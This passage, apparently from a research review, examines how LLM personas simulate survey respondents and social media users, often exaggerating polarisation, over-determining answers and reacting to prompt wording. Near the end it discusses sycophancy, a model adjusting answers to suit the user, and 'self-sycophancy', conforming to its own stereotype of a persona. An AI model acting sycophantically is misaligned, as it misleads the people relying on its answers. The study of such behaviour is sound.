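To find out how far the persona determined the answers, Suchecki and Florès fitted regressions that predicted them from the listed attributes, and tested the predictions on people left out of the fitting. They did the same for the real answers. Because simulated answers may vary more or less than human ones, they expressed the result in units of human variance:

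explained variance = *R*² × (variance of simulated answers / variance of human answers),

where *R*² is the share of the simulated variance that the regression predicts.

| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by persona | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Variance not explained by persona | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Effective dimensions, out of 15 | 9.67 | 5.03 | 5.31 |

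Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination, meaning that the attributes fix a persona's answers far more than they fix the answers of the real person it is based on. The last row shows that the personas' answers to different questions were also too strongly correlated. For *J* questions, the participation ratio equals *J* / [1 + (*J* − 1) × the average squared correlation]. Applying this formula to the table gives a typical correlation between two questions of about 0.20 for people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini.

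The models also predicted people's answers from the attributes less accurately than the regression did. When fitted to other people's answers, the regression made predictions that correlated with the real answers at 0.44, compared with 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini.

This is partly because the models relied too heavily on personal values. Values accounted for 37% of the predictable variation in people's answers, but 53% in Gemini's and 70% in GPT-5-mini's. Country mattered much more for people's answers than for either model's. The models gave most weight to attributes that resembled the question. For instance, caring for nature accounted for 70% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers about climate worry. If a few values determine the answers to many questions, those answers will be correlated.

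The personas were also far more interested in politics than the real respondents. Only 5% of Gemini's personas and 8% of GPT-5-mini's were hardly or not at all interested, compared with 55% of real people in the survey. The simulated public included almost none of the people whose opinions Converse expected to be least connected.

The design may have exaggerated the influence of values, because they always came last in the persona, just before the question. The prompt also described the persona as a consumer, an odd introduction to political questions. But the American studies by Bang and colleagues had neither feature and also found excess constraint.

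### Withholding the most influential attributes

If a few attributes dominate the answers, removing them might make the personas more varied. Suchecki and Florès tested this with GPT-5-mini and 1,000 of the personas. For each question, they withheld the three attributes that had contributed most to the predictable variation in answers. For life satisfaction, these were household income, health and main activity, such as work or retirement.

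Withholding the attributes from the persona removed about half of the variance that the persona explained. Deleting them and marking them "not recorded" gave almost the same result, so the shorter prompt was not the main cause. The answers also became less diverse. The share of personas giving the most common answer rose from 45% to 55% on average, and the total variance fell by about 30%.

GPT-5-mini also relied more on the remaining attributes, but this made up for only 14–19% of the lost contribution. An earlier version of the test removed one attribute at a time. When the most influential attribute was removed, the next in the ranking became the strongest predictor on 13 of the 15 questions.

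The effect of removing a dominant attribute varied by question. For loyalty to leaders and life satisfaction, only about a tenth of the original explained variance remained. For the two immigration questions, explained variance rose by 11–26%, and openness to new experiences became the strongest predictor. Removing a dominant attribute can therefore make the personas' answers nearly uniform or make them depend on another attribute, but it doesn't restore the differences between real people with similar profiles.

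### Could noise in human answers explain the difference?

People misread questions, guess, and answer differently depending on their mood. This noise makes their answers harder to predict and less correlated with each other. If models answer with less noise, their opinions could look more constrained than people's even if the underlying opinions were equally connected.

Suchecki and Florès checked how much noise it would take to explain the difference in predictability. They divided each *R*² by the reliability of the answers, which estimates how predictable the answers would be without noise. They measured GPT-5-mini's reliability by asking it the same questions three times, and its corrected *R*² was 0.88. They had no repeated answers from the European respondents, so they tried a range of reliability values. The corrected human *R*² is 0.27 if reliability is 0.7, and 0.38 if it is 0.5.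 For a typical question, human reliability would have to be as low as 0.22 for the two corrected figures to match, meaning more than three-quarters of the variation in people's answers would be noise.

The required reliability is implausibly low. In the ten-day retest that Bang and colleagues used, reliability ranged from 0.65 among strong partisans to 0.75 among independents, about three times the required level, although the questions and population were different. These figures also suggest that independents aren't just answering at random.

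This objection applies more strongly to the gap in effective dimensions. If people's answers to every question had a reliability of 0.7, removing the noise would reduce the human figure from 9.7 dimensions to about 7.1. The human figure would fall to Gemini's 5.0 at a reliability of about 0.53. It would match GPT-5-mini's figure at about 0.45, after a similar correction to that model's answers. Noise could therefore explain a good part of the difference in dimensions, but probably not all of it.

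The results from Bang and colleagues are more convincing, because they measured the reliability of both people and models. Gemma was about as reliable as people, so noise can't explain much of its excess correlation. Qwen was less reliable than people, so correcting both for noise would widen the difference. GPT-6.1-Sol was 1.38 times as reliable as people, but dividing its ratio of 4.65 by 1.38 still leaves its correlations about 3.4 times as strong as people's.

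Running a model repeatedly with the same persona does not reproduce the variety of views among people who share that persona's attributes. In GPT-5-mini, the variance between repeated answers was only 12% of the variance in people's answers that those attributes left unexplained.

Another way to check a simulation is to score real answers by the same standard. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, did this for 37 models using a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. The questions were about work performance, engagement and attitudes to change at work, so political stereotypes are unlikely to have affected the answers much. They combined six kinds of similarity to human data, including correlations and reliability, into one score. Real answers from 100 of the employees scored 0.89, and the best model's answers for the same 100 people scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula,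 a statistical method that imitates the distributions and correlations in other people's answers, scored 0.82.

The models usually got the direction of relationships right but made the answers too coherent, which can produce false findings. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė examined seven possible indirect effects, in which one attitude affects an outcome through another. None was detectable among the real employees, but four were statistically significant in the simulated answers. Statistical models fitted to the simulated answers also predicted the real employees' answers worse than guessing the average.

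## Which parts of a persona produce the polarisation?

Different statements in a persona exaggerate different kinds of polarisation. In the most detailed test so far, lists of loved and hated groups pushed simulated partisans' ratings of the two parties too far apart. The party label had more influence on how they judged the other side's character and whether they would follow its members online. Removing these statements can make one measure realistic, but others then remain too high or fall too low.

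### Removing political statements in layers

Michailidis and colleagues built personas from respondents to the 2020 ANES. Their example is a 32-year-old Californian woman with a graduate degree, who is a strong Democrat, considers herself slightly liberal and voted for Joe Biden. The persona also lists her job, her hobbies and the problems she thinks matter most to the country. It states that she loves Biden, scientists and journalists, among others, and hates Donald Trump and the National Rifle Association.

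The love and hate lists came from the survey's feeling thermometers. A rating of 90 or more became "You love", a rating of 10 or less became "You hate", and the researchers left out everything in between.

They then ran an ablation, removing the love and hate lists, the party identification, and the 2020 vote in turn. Even the barest personas were still political, because they kept their ideology and list of important problems.

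Before the personas had any contact with each other, each version answered a questionnaire. It included feeling thermometers, questions about whether members of each party are intelligent, honest, generous, hypocritical, selfish or mean, and questions about whom the persona would follow on social media. These are the results for GPT-4o mini, and three other models gave similar ones:

| Statements removed | Thermometer gap between own and other party | Judgements of character | Willingness to follow opponents |
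|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 points too wide | Almost completely one-sided | Very low in both parties |
| Love and hate lists | Matches the ANES | Almost unchanged | Unchanged |
| Lists and party | Too narrow | Less one-sided | Higher |
| Lists, party and past vote | Too narrow | Less one-sided | 46% of Democrats, 22% of Republicans |

The thermometer result is surprising because the lists contained true information about the ratings that the personas were supposed to reproduce, yet removing it made the averages more accurate. The conversion of ratings into words may explain this. "You love Democrats" does not distinguish a rating of 90 from one of 100, and it may lead a model to give the most extreme answer.

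With the full persona, every simulated Democrat described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every simulated Republican said the same of Democrats, even though they could answer "don't know". The ANES has no comparable questions, so the size of the exaggeration is unknown, but real partisans are unlikely to be unanimous.

Party also dominated when *LLMs generate structurally realistic social networks but overestimate political homophily* (Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues, 2024) had models choose friends for 50 personas. With GPT-3.5, the most realistic of the six models, cross-party friendships were 66% or 82% rarer than expected by chance, depending on the method. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B produced no cross-party friendships. In a study of Twitter users who followed politicians, cross-party ties were only 47% rarer than expected by chance.

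Party was still by far the strongest influence on who became friends after Chang and colleagues shuffled the attributes among the personas. The shuffling broke the correlations between party and attributes such as race and religion, which party might otherwise have stood in for.

### From answers to a social network

Exaggerated questionnaire answers could matter more or less once personas interact. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a simple Twitter-like platform where this can be tested, with 500 users whose personas were based on the ANES. At each step, one user could comment on a news headline, repost something from a feed of ten posts, or follow another user. Half of the feed came from accounts the user followed and half from popular posts by others.

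They measured segregation with the E-I index, which compares external links (*EL*), between members of different parties, with internal links (*IL*), between members of the same party:

E-I = (*EL* − *IL*) / (*EL* + *IL*).

The index runs from −1, where all links are within parties, to 1, where all are between them. The basic platform averaged −0.84 over five runs, which is the value when 8 of 100 links cross party lines, since (8 − 92) / 100 = −0.84. If links formed at random, the index would be about 0 for two parties of equal size and about −0.36 for an 80/20 split, so a negative value does not always indicate partisan preference.

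Larooij and Törnberg tried six changes to the platform: a chronological feed, less exposure for popular posts, more posts from the other party, more posts with empathetic and reasoned language, hidden follower and repost counts, and hidden biographies. Showing more empathetic and reasoned posts reduced segregation most, but only to −0.74, meaning 13 of every 100 links crossed party lines. They concluded that the problem may lie in the basic architecture of social media, where emotional reposting determines which accounts people discover and follow.

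But the personas were the same throughout, so the segregation could have come from them. Michailidis and colleagues, who include Törnberg, tested this by keeping the platform fixed and changing the personas. In their main experiment, half of each feed came from an algorithm that favoured posts by the opposing party, so the simulated users had many chances to follow opponents.

Each user had two descriptions. The private persona was part of every prompt and guided what the user reposted and whom they followed. The public biography, of up to 140 characters, was what other users saw when deciding whether to follow them. Removing the partisan statements from the biographies alone made little difference, much as hiding biographies had made little difference in the earlier study. Removing them from both descriptions greatly increased cross-party ties, so the private personas probably account for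 most of the effect. (Posts may also reveal a user's party even when the biography does not.)

With full personas, almost no links crossed party lines. Removing the love and hate lists did not change this. The largest increase in cross-party links came when the party label was removed as well. Their share then approached the 21.5% that an earlier study found among American legislators on Twitter, which still indicates a segregated network (an E-I index of −0.57). Strongly partisan users also received more reposts than others when personas were complete, and this advantage shrank as political statements were removed.

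These results undermine the simulation as evidence about the architecture of social media, since the same platform produced very different networks with different personas. They don't show that the architecture of real platforms is harmless. Showing that would take evidence about real users, or at least a simulation with realistic users.

### Why no version matched all the benchmarks

The version of the persona that best matched reality depended on the measure. Removing the love and hate lists corrected the thermometer gap but left the network almost completely segregated. Removing the party label as well brought Republicans' cross-party links close to the legislators' rate. Democrats' links came close only after the researchers also removed the past vote, and by then the thermometer gap was too narrow.

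This is to be expected if each statement affects some behaviours much more than others. Deleting a statement is also a crude correction, because it removes all of the statement's influence when only part of it may be excessive. Withholding attributes from the European personas in the previous section did not make them realistic either.

Neither benchmark represents ordinary users, since one covers legislators and the 2012 Twitter study covers only people who followed politicians. The two datasets also come from different political periods. The Twitter study conflicts with the field experiment described earlier over whether Republicans are more reluctant than Democrats to follow opponents, so a persona that matches one finding could contradict the other.

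Michailidis and colleagues recommend using ablations to find out how much a conclusion depends on the persona, rather than to search for the correct persona. If a researcher tries four versions of a persona and reports only the one that matches a chosen figure, the match is weak evidence that the simulation is realistic.

### Do personas make politics too important?

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the underlying problem is salience, or how prominent a consideration is when someone makes a decision. Surveys ask people for a position on every question but often don't record how much they care about it. A persona prompt then turns each position into an instruction that applies to every decision. A woman who told an interviewer that she detests Trump may not think about him when she sees a post about gardening, but the prompt for a model simulating her includes "You hate Donald Trump"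 every time.

In older social simulations, the researcher gave each simulated person a number for their opinion and decided how strongly it should affect behaviour. With a written persona, the researcher still supplies the opinion, but the model determines how strongly it affects behaviour.

To test this explanation, Michailidis and colleagues added "You love soccer" to half of the personas and "You hate soccer" to the rest. Political polarisation did not change in any version, although the new statement should have slightly weakened the political ones if the model divided its attention equally among all the statements. However, as they removed political statements, soccer lovers and haters became more divided from each other, which suggests that the remaining statements gained influence. This division soon levelled off and never became as strong as the political one.

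The experiment supports only part of the salience explanation. Statements do seem to compete for influence, but the explanation doesn't account for the advantage politics has. Models may have learned that partisans avoid their opponents, whereas few people choose friends by their opinion of soccer. Politics may also matter more on this platform because its users comment on news. The comparison was uneven too, because the personas had one sentence about soccer and several about politics. A more direct test would give personas the same positions but vary how much they care about them, then compare the results with people who had reported both their positions and how much they cared.

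Adding interests to a persona doesn't necessarily dilute its politics. When Chang and colleagues had a model write interests for their personas, political segregation among friends did not fall. Many of the interests were partisan. "Social justice" appeared for 62.5% of Democrats and 0.2% of Republicans, and "conservative politics" for 41.6% of Republicans and no Democrats. Such interests could also affect simulations that remove the party label but keep hobbies a model invented when it knew the person's party.

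Real people's own words can have a similar effect. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,186 users of X (formerly Twitter) who had discussed the 2024 American election. One version of each persona gave only the user's political leaning, while the other gave their biography and 30 of their tweets without stating the leaning. The models then replied to tweets that the real users had answered.

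The fuller personas were more consistent but also more partisan. With DeepSeek, the share of replies from simulated Republicans that supported their side rose from about 45% to 95%. Among users whose real tweets were neutral overall, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. The models also overused partisan symbols. Hashtags such as #MAGA appeared up to 10 to 15 times as often as in real replies. The larger Gemini model was an exception and stayed closest to the real users' politics.

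This fits the salience explanation, because the tweets came from a collection about the election. A person who wrote 30 political tweets may have written hundreds about other things, and the model received none of those. Nudo and colleagues acknowledge that including users' general tweets might have given different results.

### Partisan labels and persuasive messages

A much shorter persona can also polarise a model, depending on what the model is reacting to. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) told six small open models that they were a typical, left-leaning or right-leaning social media user. The models then rated how likely they were to endorse a message, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely).

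The messages were 7,730 tweets about the war in Ukraine and 3,532 passages from news articles on various subjects. Half of each set used one of four persuasion techniques: slogans, name-calling, emotionally loaded language, or appeals to fear or prejudice. The table gives the average ratings estimated by a statistical model.

| | Typical user | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets without these techniques | 2.92 | 3.36 | 3.43 |
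| Tweets with them | 2.10 | 2.41 | 3.43 |
| News without these techniques | 3.18 | 3.15 | 3.39 |
| News with them | 3.05 | 3.04 | 3.55 |

The personas' left and right labels had much more effect on ratings of some political messages than others. Left- and right-leaning personas gave almost the same ratings to ordinary tweets, but differed by about one point on the persuasive ones. In the news passages, the difference grew from 0.24 to about 0.5.

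It is less clear whether the persuasion techniques caused this. The persuasive and ordinary messages were different, so they may also have taken different positions. The topics in the tweets included "Ukrainian Nazis" and "Donbass Genocide", both common themes of Russian propaganda. If the models associate right-wing Americans with sympathy for Russia, they could have endorsed the position and ignored the technique. The study shows that labels polarise models, but without human ratings for comparison, it doesn't show that the models exaggerate real differences.

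Antelmi and colleagues then repeated the test with a reworded question and a reversed scale, on which 1 meant strong support. After they converted the answers back to the original scale, ratings of the same tweet differed by 1.05 points on average, about as much as the largest difference between left- and right-leaning personas. The main patterns were still broadly similar. Repeating the original question with a different random seed changed the ratings very little, so a simulation that looks stable across seeds can still be sensitive to how the prompt is worded.

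### Wording, format and length

Even the layout of a persona can change how a model behaves. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They gave two copies of a model the same strategic persona, written as a short paragraph in one condition and as a bulleted list in the other. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98% of the time with the paragraph and 23% with the list.

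Among the other models, the largest difference between any two layouts ranged from 8 points for DeepSeek to 78 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Interaction often made the effect larger. When GPT-5.2 played against simple fixed strategies, changing the layout shifted its cooperation by only 27 points on average. But interaction made the effect smaller for DeepSeek.

The same group simulated a social network of 100 users with fixed opinions on AI regulation. With GPT-5.2, changing the personas from bullets to prose hardly affected whether users posted, replied or reposted, but it often changed whom they replied to or reposted. Prose increased contact between users with different opinions by about five percentage points and made the network less segregated. The effect was smaller with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the final level of segregation did not change significantly with Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek. The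 personas differed in wording as well as layout, since the bullets gave each user's opinion as a number with a key and the prose described it in words.

Researchers have no standard way of writing personas. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common types. These address the model directly, describe someone in the third person or imitate an interview, and they may state a person's ethnicity and gender or imply them with a name such as "Ms. Garcia". The form of the answer also matters. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) found that it could determine whether a model ranked European countries in the correct order or in reverse. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), models followed their personas more closely when they answered in their own words before choosing an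 option.

The effect of a longer persona depends on what the extra text contains. In the European Parliament study, additional information helped models simulate politicians, probably because the models' training data already included something about those politicians. Details that a model invents can make simulations less accurate. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started with personas that contained only census facts, such as age, sex, race and state, and had models add progressively more detail. The more detail the models added, the further left the simulated results of the 2016, 2020 and 2024 elections moved. With Llama 3.1 70B and the most detailed personas, every state voted Democratic in the simulated 2024 election. The personas with only census facts came closest to the real results.

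One precaution is to vary the prompt. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) randomly gives each simulated respondent one of three instructions, one of three persona descriptions and its own order of attributes, then keeps these fixed for all 100 questions. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) proposes a statistical test that allows for differences between prompts with the same meaning. Both approaches make a result less likely to depend on one choice of words, but neither can correct an exaggeration that appears with every wording.

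## Do personas weigh new information or repeat the party line?

There is little evidence that personas weigh arguments as people do, but the evidence that they act out a party stereotype instead is also weaker than it first appears. In the main experiment, personas from five models received a balanced policy briefing, and none reproduced the change in real voters' opinions of the other side. However, two of the models were also given unrelated articles, on subjects such as pasta and chess, and in both the personas' answers changed after those too.

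### How to tell the two apart

A persona's first answer can't settle the matter, so researchers need to vary the information and see how the answer changes.

Suppose a Democratic persona rates its support for a carbon tax from 0 to 10, receives a text, and answers again. This invented table shows how the rating might change for four kinds of persona:

| Text | Weighs the arguments | Ignores the text | Moves towards the party line after any political text | Moves after any text |
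|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the tax works | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Evidence that the tax fails | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Article about pasta | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

After the first text, three of the four personas look the same. It takes all three texts to tell them apart.

The effect of the party label needs a separate test. Switching a persona's label may reasonably change some answers, since party affects real people's opinions too. But if the label determines the answer regardless of the arguments, the persona isn't weighing them.

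A persona that takes its party's side on every issue may still respond to arguments. A model can show excess constraint without showing rigidity, which is when its opinions hardly change after new information. It can also be rigid without excess constraint.

A persona that weighs arguments well does not necessarily simulate people well. If real Republicans ignore a sound argument, a faithful Republican persona should ignore it too. Researchers therefore need to know how real people respond to the same information.

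### What happened when real voters deliberated

One source of such evidence is deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. An ordinary poll measures what people think now, whereas a deliberative poll, as *Considered Opinions* explains, aims to show what they would think if they knew more and thought harder about the issues.

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe a large American example called America in One Room. It brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019, and all but three completed it. The participants:

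1. answered a questionnaire, which included rating 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour)
2. received a printed briefing with the strongest arguments for and against each proposal
3. discussed the proposals in moderated groups of about 13 people, staying in the same group all weekend
4. put their group's questions to panels of experts with competing views
5. answered the questionnaire again in private, with no pressure to reach agreement.

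A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same questionnaire twice but received no briefing and took part in no organised discussions.

At the start, Democrats and Republicans disagreed sharply on 26 of the proposals, and by the end their average positions were closer on 22 of them. For example, Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and Democratic support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 82% to 59%. The control group's opinions changed very little.

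The participants also felt warmer towards their opponents. On the feeling thermometer, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19.5 to 32.6, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20.2 to 34.6. The control group's ratings hardly changed. The largest increases were generally among people who had started with extreme positions on many issues.

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, found that ten months after deliberating, participants' policy opinions had largely returned to where they began. America in One Room is therefore a baseline only for opinions immediately after deliberation.

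### The same questions for personas

In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Ahmed Wali and Hassaan Tayyab used this event to test five models. They created a persona to match each of the 526 participants, using 13 attributes, including party, age, race, education, income and state.

The model first received a survey question and a persona, and had to reply with a number from 0 to 10 and nothing else. It then received the same question and persona again, with a balanced policy briefing in front of them. The second answer minus the first is the belief shift, which Wali and Tayyab compared with the human shift on the same question. They used four categories:

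- **match**: the same direction as people and a similar size
- **overshoot**: the same direction but much larger
- **reversal**: the opposite direction
- **rigidity**: almost no change.

The model gave its two answers in response to separate prompts, and the second prompt did not include the first answer. This follows the human survey, which did not show participants their earlier answers either, but people can remember what they believed. A "belief shift" in the model is therefore only the difference between its two answers.

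GPT-5.1 answered 72 questions for all 526 personas, and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 20. The other three models answered 20 questions for 100 personas.

The largest failures were on five survey statements about the opposing side ("those people"). Four of the statements are critical, such as "They are not thinking clearly", so a negative shift generally means less hostility.

| | Average shift on outgroup statements | Category |
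|---|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 | |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | Reversal |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | Overshoot |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | Overshoot |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | Overshoot |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | Rigidity |

The average change among humans was small because some people's answers moved up and others moved down, which cancelled out most of the change. Ignoring direction, people's answers moved by 2.09 points on average.

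DeepSeek gave the same answer to these statements before and after the briefing 97% of the time, compared with about 25% for people. On policy questions, however, it changed its answer 44% of the time, more often than GPT-5.1 (41%), Claude (33%) or Llama (24%).

GPT-5.1's answers moved in the opposite direction to people's on four of the five outgroup statements, but on only 12 of the 47 policy questions.

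### A scoring problem

The reported averages exaggerate the overshoot because the fifth statement is favourable, saying that "those people" have good reasons, even though there are better ones on the other side. Real participants agreed with this much more after deliberating, but the plain average counts their agreement as extra hostility. The table shows each statement separately, then the average with the favourable statement's scores reversed.

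| Change in agreement | Real participants | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| They just don't know enough | −0.01 | +1.28 | −1.18 |
| They believe some things that aren't true | −0.30 | +0.46 | −2.37 |
| They are not thinking clearly | −1.41 | +0.17 | −3.25 |
| They are looking out for their own interests | −0.35 | +0.67 | +0.13 |
| They have good reasons (favourable) | +1.01 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
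| Reported average | −0.21 | +0.50 | −1.36 |
| Average with favourable statement reversed | −0.62 | +0.53 | −1.31 |

The correction triples the human shift but hardly changes the models' shifts. GPT-5.1 still moves in the wrong direction. Gemini still overshoots, but by a factor of about 2 instead of the reported 6.5. The reported factors for Claude (5) and Llama (7) are probably too high for the same reason, though the exact figures depend on how those models answered the favourable statement.

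GPT-5.1's reversal also looks less dramatic given where its personas started. If a higher score always means more hostility, real participants' average hostility fell from 6.4 to 5.8, while the personas' average rose from 4.9 to 5.4, still below that of the people they represented.

Wali and Tayyab argue that subtracting the first answer removes such differences in starting point. It only partly does, because the starting point also affects how far an answer can move. A persona that begins with unusually low hostility has more room to rise than fall.

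### What the controls rule out

Wali and Tayyab replaced the policy briefing with Wikipedia articles on irrelevant subjects such as the history of pasta, gardening and chess. The average outgroup shift was −0.75 for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, though a persona that responds only to arguments should not have shifted.

The policy briefing made GPT-5.1's personas 1.25 points more hostile than the irrelevant articles did. This rules out the explanation that any long text makes them more hostile, and shows that the reversal required political content.

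The same control suggests that much of Gemini's movement was not a response to arguments. If the effect of adding any text and the effect of its content add up, the content explains only 0.61 points of the 1.36-point fall in hostility.

It isn't clear why an article about pasta would make a persona less hostile. The second prompt was much longer than the first and began with a heading about informational materials, which may have led to the measured tone of an ordinary AI assistant. Ye and colleagues also found that the form of a prompt had large effects in their experiments with bullets and prose, described in the previous section. Wali and Tayyab did not measure how much the answers vary when the same prompt is repeated, so the shifts can't be compared with that variation.

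Another control replaced "those people" with the name of either the opposing party or the persona's own party, and left out the 200 independents.

| Average shift | Opposing party | Own party |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | +0.24 | −1.09 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.34 | +0.42 |

The same briefing shifted the same personas' answers in opposite directions depending on which party the statements were about, so it did not just push every answer up or down the scale.

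This control also suggests that much of Gemini's overshoot could come from unclear wording in the original question. Gemini's shift was −0.34, close to the human figure, when the question named the opposing party, but about −1.5 for the same partisan personas when it said "those people". Real participants knew from context whom the phrase meant, but the model received each question in a separate prompt and may not have had enough context to tell.

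Wali and Tayyab swapped the party labels on Gemini's Democratic and Republican personas and kept the other 12 attributes the same. The label had some influence, mainly on personas based on real Democrats. But hostility fell sharply in all four combinations of label and demographics, with average shifts between −1.49 and −1.87, so the label alone did not determine the result.

The main experiment used a temperature of 0, at which a small change in probabilities can produce a large change in the answer. When Wali and Tayyab raised Gemini's temperature to 0.7, the shift was −1.55 instead of −1.36, so the overshoot did not depend on using a temperature of 0. They did not repeat this control with GPT-5.1.

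A single demographic group is unlikely to be responsible for GPT-5.1's reversal, because hostility rose in every group examined except separated and divorced personas.

The models had to answer immediately with a number, and none of these controls addresses that limitation. Wali and Tayyab also switched off GPT-5.1's reasoning, so the experiment didn't test how its personas would respond if the model first worked through the arguments in writing.

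### Attempts to fix the problem

Wali and Tayyab tried four changes to the procedure. The sizes in this table are calculated from the reported averages, so the multiples for Gemini are too high, but they can still be compared with each other.

| Change | Model | Outgroup statements reversed | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-5.1 | 4 of 5 | +0.50 |
| Adding other participants' responses | GPT-5.1 | 1 of 5 | +0.17 |
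| None | Gemini | 2 of 5 | 6.5 times human |
| Adding other participants' responses | Gemini | 1 of 5 | 18 times human |
| Reasoning before answering | Gemini | 0 of 5 | 5.7 times human |
| Putting the persona before the briefing | Gemini | 0 of 5 | 5.6 times human |
| Removing the party label | Gemini | 1 of 5 | 4.3 times human |

None of the changes corrected both the direction and the size of the shift. Adding simulated responses from other participants helped GPT-5.1, but its average shift was still in the wrong direction. The same change made Gemini's shift almost three times as large, equivalent to nearly four points on the 0–10 scale.

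Reasoning before answering seems to have corrected the direction of Gemini's shifts, but the reversals on two statements had been small, at 0.12 and 0.13 points. Wali and Tayyab did not try this with GPT-5.1, whose reversal was much clearer.

Removing the party label reduced Gemini's overshoot most, but about two-thirds of its original shift remained. Most of the shift therefore did not require an explicit label. Partisan stereotypes may still have contributed to it, because other attributes can hint at a person's party.

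### Is self-sycophancy the explanation?

Sycophancy usually means a model adjusts its answers to suit the user. Wali and Tayyab propose that their personas show self-sycophancy, in which the model conforms to its own stereotype of the persona instead of reasoning from the information provided. In their account, GPT-5.1 stereotypes partisans as hostile to the other side, while Gemini stereotypes them as loyal to their own.

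This fits the GPT-5.1 results fairly well. When the statements named the parties, its personas became more critical of the opposing party after the briefing and much less critical of their own.

The favouritism interpretation doesn't fit Gemini's results. Since most of the statements are criticisms, a shift of +0.42 for a persona's own party suggests that Republican personas agreed more with claims such as "Republicans just don't know enough". They also became less critical of Democrats, which is the opposite of favouring their own side. The favouritism interpretation could hold only if the one favourable statement caused the whole increase, which would require agreement with it to rise by at least 2.1 points.

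Independents are also a problem for the account of GPT-5.1. They have no opposing party, yet their personas shifted the most towards hostility (+0.69, compared with +0.37 for Democrats and +0.41 for Republicans). On the statement that "those people" are not thinking clearly, both Democratic and Republican personas became less hostile, as real people did, so the overall reversal came entirely from independents.

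GPT-5.1 moved in the opposite direction to humans on four of the five outgroup statements (80%), compared with 26% of policy questions. The difference is large, but five statements is a small sample, and one of the four reversals was on "They just don't know enough", where the human average fell by only 0.01.

The statistical test gave a *p*-value of 0.027, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance 2.7% of the time if the true rates were equal. That is below the usual significance threshold of 0.05, but Wali and Tayyab ran 13 main tests, and 13 independent tests at that threshold have a 49% chance of at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0038, and the result is then no longer significant. Wali and Tayyab acknowledge this and rely more on the irrelevant briefings and the named parties.

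The results for individuals don't show a consistent reversal either. Wali and Tayyab compared each GPT-5.1 persona's movements with those of the person it represented, leaving out cases where either did not change. On average, the persona moved in the opposite direction 53% of the time. This is close to the 50% expected by chance, so the personas' movements may have had little to do with the people's.

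Greater hostility after a balanced briefing wouldn't prove that a persona had ignored the arguments, because a careful reader could move in either direction. Someone who reads the other side's case for the first time and finds it weak has a reason to agree that "they believe some things that aren't true".

A direct test would give the same personas briefings that favour opposite sides, as in the carbon tax example. Wali and Tayyab compared political text with irrelevant text but did not vary which side the political text supported. Their experiment therefore shows that GPT-5.1 responded to political text, but not whether its response depended on the arguments in that text.

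### The human participants did more than read

The personas received a document, while the real participants spent a weekend talking to each other and questioning experts. Wali and Tayyab acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference between the two groups.

Meeting and working with other participants could explain much of the change seen in deliberative polls, and a persona that receives arguments about taxes and health care does neither. Fishkin and colleagues write that people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all when earlier polls tested the components separately. They attribute the warmer feelings between parties to contact, since participants met as equals, got to know their group and worked together on questions for the experts. "People began to see one another as human beings," Larry Diamond, one of the researchers, told Stanford News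 (2021).

More recent experiments also suggest that talking with other people mattered. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), real people discussed questions from deliberative polls with a language model instead of with each other. On the questions from America in One Room, the conversations moved their opinions by 0.94 points on average, but there was no evidence that they reduced partisan polarisation. Opinions became slightly more spread out, whereas the original event had brought them closer together.

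*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) is a fairer comparison in this respect, because people and their matching personas received the same three comments on a topic. The people's opinions changed only slightly, towards more balanced positions.

A briefing alone may therefore hardly change people's answers. If so, DeepSeek's unchanged answers about the other side could be the most realistic of the five models', even though Wali and Tayyab count them as a failure. Gemini, Claude and Llama would still change their answers too much.

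GPT-5.1's increase in hostility is harder to judge. Fishkin and colleagues expect that information alone would often backfire among partisans and entrench their views, but Wali and Tayyab cite Wood and Porter (2019), who found essentially no backfire across 52 issues and 10,100 people. Giving only the briefing to a random group of real voters would settle whether this material backfires.

### Do models respond to arguments without a persona?

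Models can respond to the content of arguments when they have no persona. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) tested nine models on 107 contested issues, using human-written arguments for both sides. A model might receive arguments for one side only, three for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for each. On many issues, the models' positions changed substantially depending on which arguments they received.

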